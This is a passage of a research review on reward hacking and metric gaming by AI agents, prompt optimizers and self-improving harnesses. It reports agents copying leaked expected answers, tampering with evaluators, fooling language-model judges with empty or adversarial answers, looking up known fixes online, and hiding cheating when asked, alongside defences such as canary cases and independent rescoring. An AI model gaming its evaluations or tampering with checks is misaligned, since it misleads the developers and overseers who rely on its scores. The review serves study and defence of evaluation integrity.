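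The largest false gains came from evaluator tampering. In early runs, the agents could open files, and their workspaces contained saved results from earlier evaluations, including the expected answers. Some agents listed the folder, opened the results and copied the answer for the current case. One wrote in its reasoning, "We will output this exact string." On a suite of 47 contract cases, these runs scored 100 percent. After Wahi removed the saved results and the file tools, the same system scored 68.1 percent, or 32 cases. Runs that used the exploit also scored 100 percent on five other suites, where scores without it ranged from 35.3 to 88.9 percent.

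Some of the clean scores may be too low. In one baseline run without file tools, four cases timed out because the prompt still told the agent to read a reference file before answering. But copying answers was clearly the main problem, as the logs record the agents doing it.

### A test case that no honest agent can pass

A mistake in writing one of the 47 contract cases exposed the copying. The case's reference answer required the agent to report the period at the end of a standard introductory sentence as a fatal violation. No sensible analysis would produce that answer, so any run that didn't copy should have failed the case, but the runs that scored 100 percent had passed it.

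After this accident, Wahi began deliberately planting such cases, called canaries, in the suites. A perfect score now triggers a search for leaked answers before anyone accepts the result. The method works no matter how the agent obtained the answers. It is especially useful in small suites, where an honest score can be close to perfect. On the nine-case suite, a clean run passed eight, so copying answers added only one pass and would have been easy to miss.

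A canary detects leaked answers but not other kinds of gaming. It would not have caught the preamble of standard terms or the missing rubric, since neither depended on knowing the answers. An agent could also avoid detection by failing the canary on purpose, though Wahi has not seen this. Developers should probably keep canaries out of the cases that the optimizer reads, because the optimizer would treat a canary like any other failed case. It might add a rule about reporting periods, just as it deleted the tax rules to satisfy a wrong label.

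### Tuning the judge on a small sample

After the judge-tuning loop ran on 15 repositories, the judge's scores exactly matched the reference scores in 80 percent of cases. With the same prompt, the judge matched the reference scores on only 28 of all 54 repositories (51.9 percent). If it still matched 12 of the original 15, it matched only 16 of the other 39 (41 percent).

Wahi attributes the gap to overfitting, which here would mean fitting noise, but the source of the reference scores may also have contributed. Senior engineers scored only 15 repositories. For the other 39, the reference scores came from a language model that Wahi had tuned until its scores were within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average. If the engineers' 15 were also the tuning subset, as the description suggests, the judge was tested on new repositories and against a different scorer at the same time. Having engineers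 score some of the other 39 would show how much each change mattered.

Six rounds of revising the judge brought little progress on the full suite. Exact agreement began at 46.3 percent, and four rounds of clearer definitions, extra rules and requests for step-by-step checking left it between 42.6 and 46.3 percent. In the sixth round, Wahi kept the rubric unchanged but made the judge write its reasons before its score instead of after, and agreement rose from 42.6 to 51.9 percent. It is plausible that the new order helped, because a judge that gives the score first may write reasons to justify it. But the gain is only five repositories over the previous round and three over the first, and each round was measured in a single run, so the test needs to be repeated on more cases.

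### How much the field study can support

The study gives unusually specific accounts of how scores failed, but its quantitative evidence is weak. Wahi is the only author, and outsiders can't rerun the work because the systems are internal. The suites have 9 to 100 cases, the pass rates come from single runs, and all the models belong to one family. Wahi also did not search for failures systematically, so the study can't show how common each kind of failure is.

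The paper also gives inconsistent sizes for the tuning subset, 15 in one place and 10 in another. It states that only a human audit caught the prompt that had no rubric, but a table lists the same incident among 13 interventions by automatic checks. The second inconsistency matters because the paper recommends such checks. In six of the other interventions, which were more ordinary, the Teacher approved an edit, the pass rate fell, and the system undid the change. In one case the rate fell from 88.9 to 33.3 percent, even though a language model had judged the edit sound.

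The best evidence of real improvement comes from the largest suite, where one search raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. Wahi considers such similar gains unlikely to be a coincidence, but the held-out gain is only two cases. The same kind of judge graded both sets, so a prompt that exploited the judge could also have produced similar gains on both.

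### How easily judges accept bad answers

Judges can agree with people fairly well overall and still have biases that a search can exploit. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that strong judges agree with human preferences roughly 80 percent of the time. It also lists biases related to the order of answers, their length, and whether the judge's own model wrote them. Wahi gives examples from code review in which neat style hid serious faults. One judge gave a program 4 out of 5 for robustness, while a human expert gave it 1 because it steadily used up memory and would eventually crash. Another judge praised code that silently discarded every error, calling it defensive.

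*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested how far a judge could be manipulated by submitting systems that gave the same useless answer to every request. Answers containing only self-praise or a request for a high rating won less than 1 percent of comparisons judged by a 2023 version of GPT-4. An answer designed to confuse the judge about what it was grading won 76.8 percent on AlpacaEval 2.0, a popular benchmark, after a standard correction for length. Adding text found by an automatic search raised this to 86.5 percent, compared with 57.5 percent for the best genuine system with a verified result.

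The search used requests from a different, public dataset, so the exploit worked on requests that were not used to find it, and held-out data would not have exposed it. But the researchers set out to cheat and wrote the starting answer by hand, and a search for adversarial text without that answer was ineffective. An ordinary prompt optimizer, which edits task instructions, would be much less likely to find such an answer.

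Much simpler text can fool a judge that compares an answer with a reference solution. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when a training run collapsed. The model had stopped solving problems and wrote only short openings such as "Thought process:", which the judge accepted as correct. The researchers then tested ten such answers, including a blank space and single punctuation marks, on many judges. The table gives the percentage of these answers that some of the judges accepted on a set of factual and commonsense questions.

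| Judge | Average of the ten answers | Most successful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2 | 79.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4 | 70.5 |
| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 28.9 |
| o1 | 0.9 | 3.4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7 | 4.1 |

The rates also depend on the questions. On a different set, o1 accepted "Thought process:" 10.8 percent of the time. Zhao and colleagues nearly eliminated the problem in their own judges by training them on 20,000 added examples of empty openings marked as wrong. Some more recent judges are much more resistant. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested 14 kinds of empty or misleading answer. One specialized judge accepted each kind on at most 0.4 percent of problems, and a 2026 Qwen model was vulnerable to essentially one kind.

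A judge's flaw can only affect a search that reaches it. Lyu and colleagues studied this by training a small language model on a judge's verdicts. They predicted which flaw the model would exploit first by calculating each answer's *exposure*:

exposure = how often the model produces the answer × how often the judge accepts it.

With 256 responses per training step, an answer that the model gives 2 percent of the time and the judge accepts 60 percent of the time earns about 3.1 rewards per step. An answer that the judge accepts 90 percent of the time earns about 1.2 if the model gives it 0.5 percent of the time. The more common answer should therefore take over first, although the judge is less likely to accept it. Exploitation occurred in 12 runs of the main experiments. The answer with the highest exposure came first in all 12, while the answer the judge accepted most often came first in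 six.

Lyu and colleagues had to teach the model these bad answers beforehand. The original model gave them only 19 times in about 175,000 responses, and it did not learn to exploit the flaw when trained without this preparation. The experiment therefore explains which flaw a search is likely to find, but not how often searches find one. It also changed the model's weights, while a prompt search leaves them fixed. The same reasoning should still apply, because a prompt search can only keep behavior that some candidate prompt brings out. An optimizer can easily suggest a preamble of standard legal terms, and a model can easily write one, but neither can easily produce the text that fooled GPT-4.

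### Essays that improve only for the judge

A loop can inflate a judge's scores even if it never selects among candidates. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) used one language model as both author and judge. The judge scored a college application essay and suggested improvements, the author rewrote it, and the process repeated five times. The researchers used 23 essays written by people and hired 23 annotators with humanities backgrounds to score the results with the same rubric as the model. Three annotators scored each version without seeing the others.

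With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores and stayed high, while the human scores fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising for grammar and punctuation, but the human scores for depth, detail and style leveled off or fell.

Pan and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 score each essay in a fresh conversation, without the earlier drafts and comments. These scores stayed close to the human ones, so the gap was not simply due to GPT-3.5 grading essays badly. The gap was clear when the author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, but was no longer statistically significant when they saw different numbers. Pan and colleagues suggest that an author and judge that share a model and history come to misread the rubric in the same way. The gap was smaller with GPT-4, and human scores for its essays rose in the later rounds.

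This is evaluator exploitation, and a new conversation with the same model is enough to reveal most of it. The finding may not apply to every prompt optimizer, since many have the judge score each answer separately. Wahi raises a related concern about the Teacher. The optimizer can revise a rejected edit up to three times with access to the earlier objections, so an edit that finally passes may only be better at satisfying the Teacher. The Teacher keeps no memory between reviews. The evidence from the essays suggests this should reduce the risk, but Wahi did not test it.

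Pan and colleagues contrast their result with a concurrent study by Alexander Pan and others, in which a language model repeatedly rewrote tweets to get more engagement and the tweets also became more toxic. The score in that study left out toxicity, which people care about, whereas the essay judge gave inflated scores for the qualities it was supposed to assess.

### Rescoring with another judge

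Another survey, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), warns against using the same judge to guide a search and to report its results.

Elganayni and colleagues tuned prompts for four language models against one of two judges, Qwen3-32B or the stricter DeepSeek-V3, and then had both judges score the results on 2,541 new questions. The table shows the gain over the original prompt on a 100-point scale, averaged over the four models.

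| Prompts tuned against | Gain according to Qwen3-32B | Gain according to DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.1 | 4.2 |

Prompts tuned against Qwen gained slightly more when DeepSeek judged the outputs than when Qwen did. For three of the four models, they also received higher scores from DeepSeek than the prompts tuned against DeepSeek. These results suggest that the prompts did not mainly exploit quirks of Qwen, because such prompts should have gained much less with DeepSeek.

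Elganayni and colleagues conclude that lenient judges are better guides because their comments encourage general methods, while a strict judge's comments lead to narrow prohibitions. Some of the prompts tuned against DeepSeek fit this description, with rules about particular types of company and a made-up method for solving cases. But the experiment used only two judges, which differ in much more than leniency, and only one search for each combination of model and judge. Qwen may just write more useful comments. Tuning one model against the lowest score from a panel of three judges raised that score by only 0.8 points, so adding judges doesn't necessarily improve the search.

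The two judges may also share biases. Elganayni and colleagues read the ten answers whose scores had improved most and found them more detailed and legally plausible than the originals. All ten were also longer, and judges often score long answers higher. Because these ten were chosen for their large gains, they don't show whether typical answers improved.

*LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* reports a similar check on a question-answering task. Its prompts had scored 0.18 points higher on a five-point scale than those of a competing optimizer when Llama 3.3 was used both to guide the optimization and to grade the answers. When four judges from other model families rescored the same answers, the lead was between 0.09 and 0.20 points. But the competing optimizer also relied on a language-model judge, so if both methods had learned to exploit judges to the same extent, the difference between their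 scores would not reveal it. A comparison with the unoptimized prompt would be more informative.

Lumer and colleagues came closer to separating the sources of a false gain. They optimized two prompts for a research agent that searches a fixed collection of documents and writes reports with citations. A report with the wrong answer scored zero. Other reports scored from 0 to 1, depending mostly on whether their links worked and whether judges found that the sources were relevant and supported the claims. The score rose by 0.202 on the 24 validation tasks but by only 0.079 on 500 tasks about new topics.

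The winning prompt raised the score on the training questions by only 0.090, about as much as on new topics, even though nearly half of the prompt consisted of those questions and their answers. With the original prompt, the agent had already passed the check for correct answers on 92 percent of the training questions, which left little to gain from memorizing answers. Lumer and colleagues conclude that most of the difference between 0.202 and 0.079 came from selecting a winner on a few noisy scores. In two further searches, the gains on new topics were 0.130 and 0.112.

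The remaining gain does not appear to be specific to the original judges. When a judge from a different company rescored 12 tasks, the gain was 0.129, compared with 0.069 from the original judges on the same tasks. Much of the gain came from rules that a person would recognize as good practice, such as giving each claim its own citation and checking that the cited page supports it. A prompt with only these rules, and no memorized answers, achieved 0.047 of the total gain of 0.083 on 100 tasks, though neither the 0.047 nor the remaining 0.036 was statistically significant by itself.

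The kind of feedback seemed to matter more than the precision of the scores. When the optimizer received comments on each part of the score, average scores on new topics rose by 0.075. When it received only a single number, average scores rose by 0.040 on the validation tasks but fell by 0.021 on new topics. Each average comes from only two searches, so the exact figures are unreliable. But the result is plausible, because a total score alone doesn't identify what went wrong.

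There is still little human evidence on optimized prompts. One author labeled 48 citations without knowing the judges' decisions. The original judge agreed with these labels 80 percent of the time on whether a source supported a claim, and most of its errors came from being too lenient. The labels help estimate the judge's accuracy on individual citations, but there are far too few to measure a gain of 0.079. Measuring it would require people to grade several hundred reports from before and after the search, without knowing which prompt produced each one.

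## Audits of agent benchmarks

Researchers also look for metric gaming after the fact by inspecting benchmarks, submitted agents, and run logs. An audit may show that a benchmark has a flaw an agent could exploit, that an agent did exploit one, or that an automated search kept a version of an agent because it exploited one. Most audits show only that a flaw exists or that an agent exploited it.

### Missing held-out sets

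*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor et al., 2024; journal version 2025) surveyed 33 agent benchmarks. These benchmarks typically have only a few hundred tasks, and developers can program knowledge of the tasks into an agent. In principle, a lookup table could score 100 percent on many of them. Such a table would fail on held-out tasks, but 17 of the benchmarks had none and no indication that any would be added.

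Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks for more general agents need held-out data that differ more from the visible tasks. Only 8 of the 33 benchmarks met this standard, even counting those whose developers only intended to add a suitable set. The count involves some guesswork, because many benchmark papers don't make clear how general the tested agents are supposed to be.

The paper's main example is WebArena, which has 812 tasks on copies of six websites. The leading agent at the time, STeP, solved 35.8 percent of them, over 10 percentage points more than the next best. Its developers had written fixed procedures for particular tasks. For example, STeP opens a Reddit user's profile by adding a preset ending to the site's address.

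This procedure works for any user on the copied site, so more tasks of the same kind would not expose it. It would fail if Reddit changed its address format, so a benchmark for agents that must keep working on these sites needs held-out tasks on altered versions of them, which WebArena lacked. The procedure is also useless on an unfamiliar site, so a benchmark for web agents in general needs held-out websites, which WebArena also lacked.

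Kapoor and colleagues don't accuse STeP's developers of cheating, because the developers had set out to build procedures for tasks known in advance. The score is misleading only to people who take it as a measure of success on the web in general. This benchmark specialization came from people writing code by hand.

### Flaws that an agent could exploit

In April 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, reported that its agent could score well on eight popular benchmarks without doing any of the tasks. According to *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026), the agent scored 100 percent on six of them, about 98 percent on GAIA and 73 percent on OSWorld.

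*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), another Berkeley paper, covers ten benchmarks and explains the method in more detail. Its auditing program, BenchJack, directs a coding agent to map how a benchmark computes its scores, look for flaws, and build an exploit. The exploit must go through the benchmark's official entry point and use only the information and actions available to a model in a normal run. BenchJack achieved nearly perfect scores on nine benchmarks and less than 90 percent on the tenth, AgentBench.

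BenchJack reported 219 flaws, which the researchers sort into eight classes. Several of these would allow evaluator tampering:

- The agent and the evaluator share an environment.
- The agent can reach the reference answers.
- The evaluator runs code that the agent supplies.
- The evaluator trusts results that the agent can alter.

Judges that follow instructions hidden in an answer, loose text matching, and gaps in the scoring logic would also allow evaluator exploitation. The remaining class of flaw, excessive permissions, makes other flaws easier to exploit. The main exploit on six of the ten benchmarks relied on a shared environment or misplaced trust in the agent's results.

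Repairing such flaws one at a time often failed. After a coding agent patched each benchmark, the original exploits stopped working almost everywhere. But when BenchJack searched again, its success rate had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. On those four, up to three rounds of patching brought the share of exploitable tasks below 10 percent. The others had deeper problems that require a redesign, such as running the agent and the evaluator in the same process.

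These scores show how much an agent could gain by trying to cheat. BenchJack had instructions to find exploits and ordinary agents don't, so the scores don't show how much of any published score is false. The ten working exploits confirm the most serious flaws, but many of the 219 flaws affect a single task and may not be exploitable on their own.

Flaws in a benchmark can also make scores too low. *Benchmarks as Software*, an audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0, found defects in 28 of the benchmark's 89 command-line tasks. Fixing them raised agents' scores by up to 12 points and hardly changed their ranking. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) found that a leaderboard had recorded about half of one agent's customer-service conversations as failures because the way they ended never triggered grading. This error made a general-purpose agent look much worse than a specialized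 one, although neither had gamed the benchmark.

### Agents that looked up the answers

SWE-bench Pro tests agents on real bugs in public software that people have already fixed, so agents may be able to find the solutions online or in the project's version history. Cursor, which sells coding agents, audited how often they do this. In the audit, described in Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a language model read 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 without knowing which had passed. It classified 63 percent of the successful runs as cases where Opus had retrieved the known fix instead of working one out.

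Cursor then removed the project history and restricted internet access, and the score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent. The 63 percent of successful runs that had retrieved a fix accounted for about 55 points of the original score, so the score would have fallen to about 32 percent if Opus had been unable to solve any of those tasks by itself. If the audit was accurate and the restrictions worked, Opus could fix roughly three-quarters of the bugs whose solutions it had looked up.

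The effect also differed between models. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than 1 point on SWE-bench Pro, while Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7 to 54.0 percent. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the restrictions moved Composer from ninth place to last among 18 combinations of model and effort setting. Unlike a uniform error, this difference would bias a search that chose between models by their unrestricted scores toward those that look up more answers.

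Cursor has a commercial interest in these results, since it competes with other sellers of coding agents and recommends private benchmarks such as its own. But it reported that its own model had the largest drop, which makes the audit more credible. The exact rates depend on the setup. Agents tried to find the answer more often when their prompt told them to keep working, and Cursor used copies of the tasks from before SWE-bench's maintainers removed later project history.

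The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found far fewer cases when it audited results on Cybench, a benchmark of 40 cybersecurity tasks. It identified three solutions that GPT-5 had found online, one that o3 had found, and none by the other models tested. These were older models, and the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison with Cursor's figures. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) used a language model to help inspect the logs and also found agents searching for a benchmark's answers on Hugging Face, a site that hosts many public datasets.

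All these agents exploited a flaw during ordinary runs, with no outer search selecting among versions of them.

### Harnesses that contained answers

Some developers have submitted harnesses that included a benchmark's answers. The best-documented cases involve Terminal-Bench, whose maintainers describe them in a *leaderboard integrity update*. OpenBlock had stored encrypted solutions inside its agent, OB-1. The maintainers removed OB-1 from the leaderboard, and OpenBlock publicly apologized.

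In *How to Achieve #1 on Terminal Bench*, Monk Z (2026) reports that an archived copy of the software contained recordings of successful runs on 48 tasks, more than half of the benchmark, and instructions for the agent to consult the recording that matched its task. The software also contained eight guides to particular kinds of benchmark task, and code that delayed the agent so that its running time would look normal. Monk Z works on a competing agent, but the maintainers confirmed the central finding in their statement.

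The recordings count as evaluator tampering because they gave the agent the answers. The guides are closer to benchmark specialization. Monk Z considers using such guides a reasonable way to build an agent if the developers disclose them.

Another company, QuantFlow, uploaded the benchmark's test files along with its agent, Pilot, and said this was an accident. A third agent, ForgeCode, starts each task by writing itself a file of notes. In several runs, it downloaded the solution from the internet and put it in the notes. Terminal-Bench lists this as an instance of cheating, although it gave those runs a score of zero, its penalty for reward hacking by a model.

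Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues discarded their results for an agent on TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark, after they analyzed logs and found data leakage in its harness.

The developers of OB-1 and Pilot put the material into their packages themselves, and ForgeCode fetched it during a run. Nothing in these accounts suggests that an automated search selected the designs.

### What automated harness searches selected

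Harnesses that a program has tuned on a benchmark are the best place to look for selection effects. In *Meta-Harness*, Lee and colleagues searched for a better Terminal-Bench 2 harness and tested the result on the same 89 tasks used in the search. The winner solved 76.4 percent, compared with 74.7 percent for a hand-designed harness using the same model, a lead of fewer than two tasks. They argue that the benchmark is too small to split into search and test sets. They also checked the new harnesses for text copied from particular tasks, which can reveal stored answers but not whether the search fitted noise.

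Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, tested a similar search method using separate tasks for tuning and evaluation. When the search had access to test results from Terminal-Bench 2.1, it raised the average success rate of three models only from 67.6 to 69.7 percent on the tasks it was tuned on. On held-out tasks, the new harnesses brought no gain on average, with changes ranging from −1.4 to +1.2 percentage points. The search appears to have fitted noise, though the gain on the tuning tasks was small to begin with. Running the original harness five times and keeping any solution that passed the tests gave a success rate of 82.0 percent.

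*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested an evolved harness on tasks increasingly unlike those used to tune it, much as Kapoor and colleagues recommend. A four-round search on three systems-optimization tasks raised their average score by 0.12. The gain was 0.06 on other tasks of that type, 0.03 with a different language model, and not clearly above zero on unrelated types of task. The improvement was real but narrow, so calling the harness a better research agent in general would mistake benchmark specialization for general improvement.

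Held-out tasks can't reveal a shortcut that works on the whole benchmark. In one collection of financial documents, for example, a statement of units such as "in thousands of dollars" nearly always comes just before a table, so a search might add a rule to the harness to look for units there. In *Bad Genius*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) test for such shortcuts by changing a benchmark's formatting, but not its questions or answers, and measuring how much of a harness's gain remains.

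Zhu and colleagues tested an existing search method, HarnessEvolve, on 21 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro V2, and its gain fell from 8.57 to 3.81 points after the format changed. With five runs per task, that is a drop from nine extra successes to four, which could easily be due to chance. Stronger evidence comes from a test on 208 artificial accounting tasks with planted shortcuts. Removing the shortcuts reduced HarnessEvolve's gain from 11.7 to 3.0 points (95 percent interval for the loss: 2.4 to 14.9 points), while two other search methods showed no such loss. An automated search can therefore favor a shortcut that held-out tasks don't expose, but this benchmark was built to contain one. Zhu and colleagues were also promoting their own search method, which kept its gain in both tests.

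*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) is the audit that comes closest to testing for selection in real runs. The researchers used a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to search published code changes from five systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, for edits that compromised how a system runs, scores, selects or records its versions. They then counted how many of these edits remained in the ancestry of the final best agents.

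| System | Rounds with at least one suspect edit, percent | Suspect edits behind the final best agent, average |
|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6 | not available |
| HyperAgents | 73.6 | 5.2 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3 | 0.3 |

In HyperAgents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, some edits from the first ten rounds survived to the end of runs lasting 80 to 100 rounds.

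These rates are probably less alarming than they look. In a test with planted edits, Luna missed a quarter of the tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3 percent of the harmless edits. If its errors were independent, a round with 15 harmless edits would have a 62 percent chance of at least one false alarm. The real chance could be lower, because ordinary edits may be easier to judge than the planted ones, which the researchers had matched to tampering at the same location.

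The audit also doesn't show that the searches selected these edits because they raised the score. Its definition of tampering covers faults such as incomplete records, whether or not they helped the agent. A harmful edit can survive because the same version contained a useful one, or because later versions inherited it. To tell these cases apart, researchers could remove each suspect edit and rescore the agent with both the original evaluator and an independent one. If only the original score fell, the edit had produced a false gain that the search could reward. The removed markers in the Darwin Gödel Machine are stronger evidence than anything in this audit, because its developers traced a perfect score to one change.

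## Is the outer search or the model inside responsible for an exploit?

An exploit ends up in a finished pipeline only if a proposer suggests a change that makes it possible, the inner model carries it out, and the selection rule keeps the change. In the document-review pipeline, the proposer might add an instruction to look through the working folder for useful material. The inner model then finds the lawyers' answers and copies them, the score rises, and the search keeps the instruction.

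Some systems don't have all of these parts. A GPU kernel contains no language model, so the proposer, the agent that optimizes the kernel, writes the whole exploit. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents rewrite their own code, so one language model can both suggest an exploit and carry it out.

### How a rare exploit becomes a common result

Suppose each proposal has a 0.5 percent chance of containing an exploit, the exploit always works, and selection always keeps it because it scores highest. A search of 100 steps has a 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61 percent, chance of avoiding every exploit, so it ends with one about 39 percent of the time. A developer who read 20 proposals before the search would have about a 90 percent chance of seeing no exploit.

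More generally, let p be the chance that a proposal suggests the exploit, c the chance that the inner model carries it out well enough to raise the score, and k the chance that selection then keeps it. The chance of ending with an exploit after n steps is

1 − (1 − p·c·k)ⁿ.

| Situation | Chance per step, percent | After 100 steps, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit in 0.5 percent of proposals, always works, always kept | 0.5 | 39 |
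| Proposer suggests it half as often | 0.25 | 22 |
| Inner model carries it out half the time | 0.25 | 22 |
| Selection rejects nine out of ten exploits | 0.05 | 5 |

The three chances multiply, so reducing any one of them to zero prevents the exploit, and responsibility can't be divided into shares such as 60 percent for the search and 40 percent for the model. An experiment can still measure how much the exploit rate changes when one part is replaced and the others stay the same.

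The formula assumes independent proposals, but a language model may repeat the same suggestion. If the model proposed the exploit at every step in one run out of 200 and never in the others, the average would still be 0.5 percent per proposal, but only 0.5 percent of searches would end with an exploit. Real searches probably fall between the two extremes. In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, the rate rose from 26.4 percent at 10 steps to 57.8 percent at 100, whereas a constant, independent chance per step would have raised it to about 95 percent.

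Selection can also amplify something the inner model already does occasionally. Suppose the model copies from a leftover answer file in 2 percent of cases. If the pipeline passes 70 percent of contracts without copying, this adds only 0.6 points to the pass rate, too little to distinguish from noise. The proposer then adds an instruction to read every file in the folder before starting, and copying rises to 50 percent. That adds 15 points, or six contracts out of 40, so the search will very likely keep the edit. The instruction looks harmless and the model does the copying, but without selection the copying would have stayed rare.

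### Search without a capable model, and models without a search

An outer search can find exploits without a capable model. Random mutation produced the program that deleted its target files, and gradient descent led DARTS to networks made entirely of skip connections. Small changes could reach both exploits, so the search only had to keep whatever scored best.

Language models also cheat without an outer search. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic cybersecurity tasks with explicit rules. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. According to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1 percent), and Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate, 7.8 percent. The models searched the internet for solutions,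 attacked systems outside the task and probed the evaluation software for leaked answers. AISI attributes such behavior largely to how developers train their models, including alignment training, and not to capability alone.

An agent that works for a long time may run its own search, which makes some of these tests harder to interpret. Prasad and colleagues imposed no outer search in *BAITBENCH*, but they instructed agents to keep each edit that improved the public score and undo the rest. The agents therefore both proposed edits and applied the rule for selecting them. Their hacking rates ranged from 20.8 percent for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Kimi's rate was low partly because it logged no experiments in some runs. It hacked in 46.8 percent of the runs in which it logged any.

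*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) comes closer to isolating the model's role. Agents had to solve programming problems that included a faulty test, which correct code would fail. They could report the fault or break their instructions by writing code just to pass the test. When agents using GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, only 7 percent cheated.

### Changing the model

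If the setup around the models stays the same, differences in cheating must come from the models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI security company, reports the share of runs in which agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. In December 2026, the rates ranged from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

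*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) uses scenarios from 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. The confidence intervals are wide, so small differences in rank mean little. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, cheated in 4.1 percent of runs, with an interval from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. But the gap between the top and bottom of the list is too large to be explained by chance. Models from the same developer also differ a lot. The older Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 percent of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent, far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash.

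These differences can be attributed to the models only if every model ran in the same harness. The tracker's definition of cheating is also broader than metric gaming. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files and deleted a file that another team was using. Gray Swan funds its public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

A model with a low cheating rate on the tracker could still be unsafe in a long search. If each of 100 independent runs had a 0.8 percent chance of cheating, there would be a 55 percent chance that at least one cheated. A model that cheated in 20 percent of runs on one scenario and never on the other 24 would also average 0.8 percent, but its risk of cheating in a pipeline that resembled that one scenario would be much higher than the average.

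*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on text-based games and also found large differences between them. In two-player games, the hacking rate depended mainly on the model and hardly at all on how the prompt described the opponent. Most models hacked more on harder tasks, so the model was not the only cause. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) ran many models in one simple harness, which made a cleaner comparison possible. Its programming problems let agents hard-code the expected answers or edit the test files.

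The models differed less in the kernel experiments that Zhao and colleagues reprint than on Gray Swan's tests. Without any remedy, the hacking rate was 70.5 percent for GPT-5.1-Codex and 84.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, but GPT-5.1-Codex had the larger average gap between visible and real gains. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the problem is systemic and not specific to one model. However, their measure also counts gains from luck, which a model could produce without cheating, and this may explain the smaller difference between models.

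### Changing what surrounds the model

Prasad and colleagues tested the harness's effect on hacking by moving two models from their developers' own coding tools to a shared one called OpenCode. After balancing the task settings, GPT-5.4's hacking rate was 4.7 points higher in the shared harness and Claude Sonnet 4.6's was 4.2 points lower. Neither change was statistically significant, but with only about 100 comparisons per model, the test could easily have missed an effect of 10 points. The harnesses were also general-purpose coding tools, not products of a search that rewarded high scores.

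*The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tests four models in each of five harnesses, on tasks that require following banking rules. One Qwen model handled 93.6 percent of cases correctly when a reviewer checked its work, but 82.1 percent when it had to search for the rules itself. One of the DeepSeek models showed no harness effect. The evidence that the effect differs between models is only suggestive (p = 0.07), and the study measured compliance, not attempts to raise a score. Still, the pattern illustrates why testing in a single harness may give a misleading ranking of models.

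In Vaid's experiments, a single sentence in the instructions made a large difference. When the instructions included a sentence about the system accepting code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents working in teams cheated. Both groups had an empty record of earlier work and the same rule against cheating.

Vaid also studied how cheating spreads through a shared record, which resembles the archive of past candidates that many proposers read. The record contained other agents' code, with labels showing whether the system had accepted it. Adding one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna, from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1, and from 17 to 58 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 was unaffected and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

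If proposers in an outer search respond in the same way, selection contributes in two ways, by keeping the first exploit and by marking it as a success for the proposer to imitate. The chance p would then jump after the first exploit instead of staying at 0.5 percent. Rejecting an exploit may not prevent imitation. In another of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing one in the record. A search should therefore remove rejected exploits from the material its proposer reads, or at least attach a warning. When honest agents posted one warning about the faulty test, the number of cheaters fell from 61 of 80 to 12, and a second warning reduced it to 2.

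These experiments make copying unusually attractive, because no honest code could pass the faulty test. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of them. The effect also depends on the problem. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread widely on one problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on another.

### AIDE²: a long search that reduced hacking

The best evidence on how an outer search changes hacking comes from AIDE², which Weco AI describes in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*. In AIDE², a search rewrites the code around a fixed inner model.

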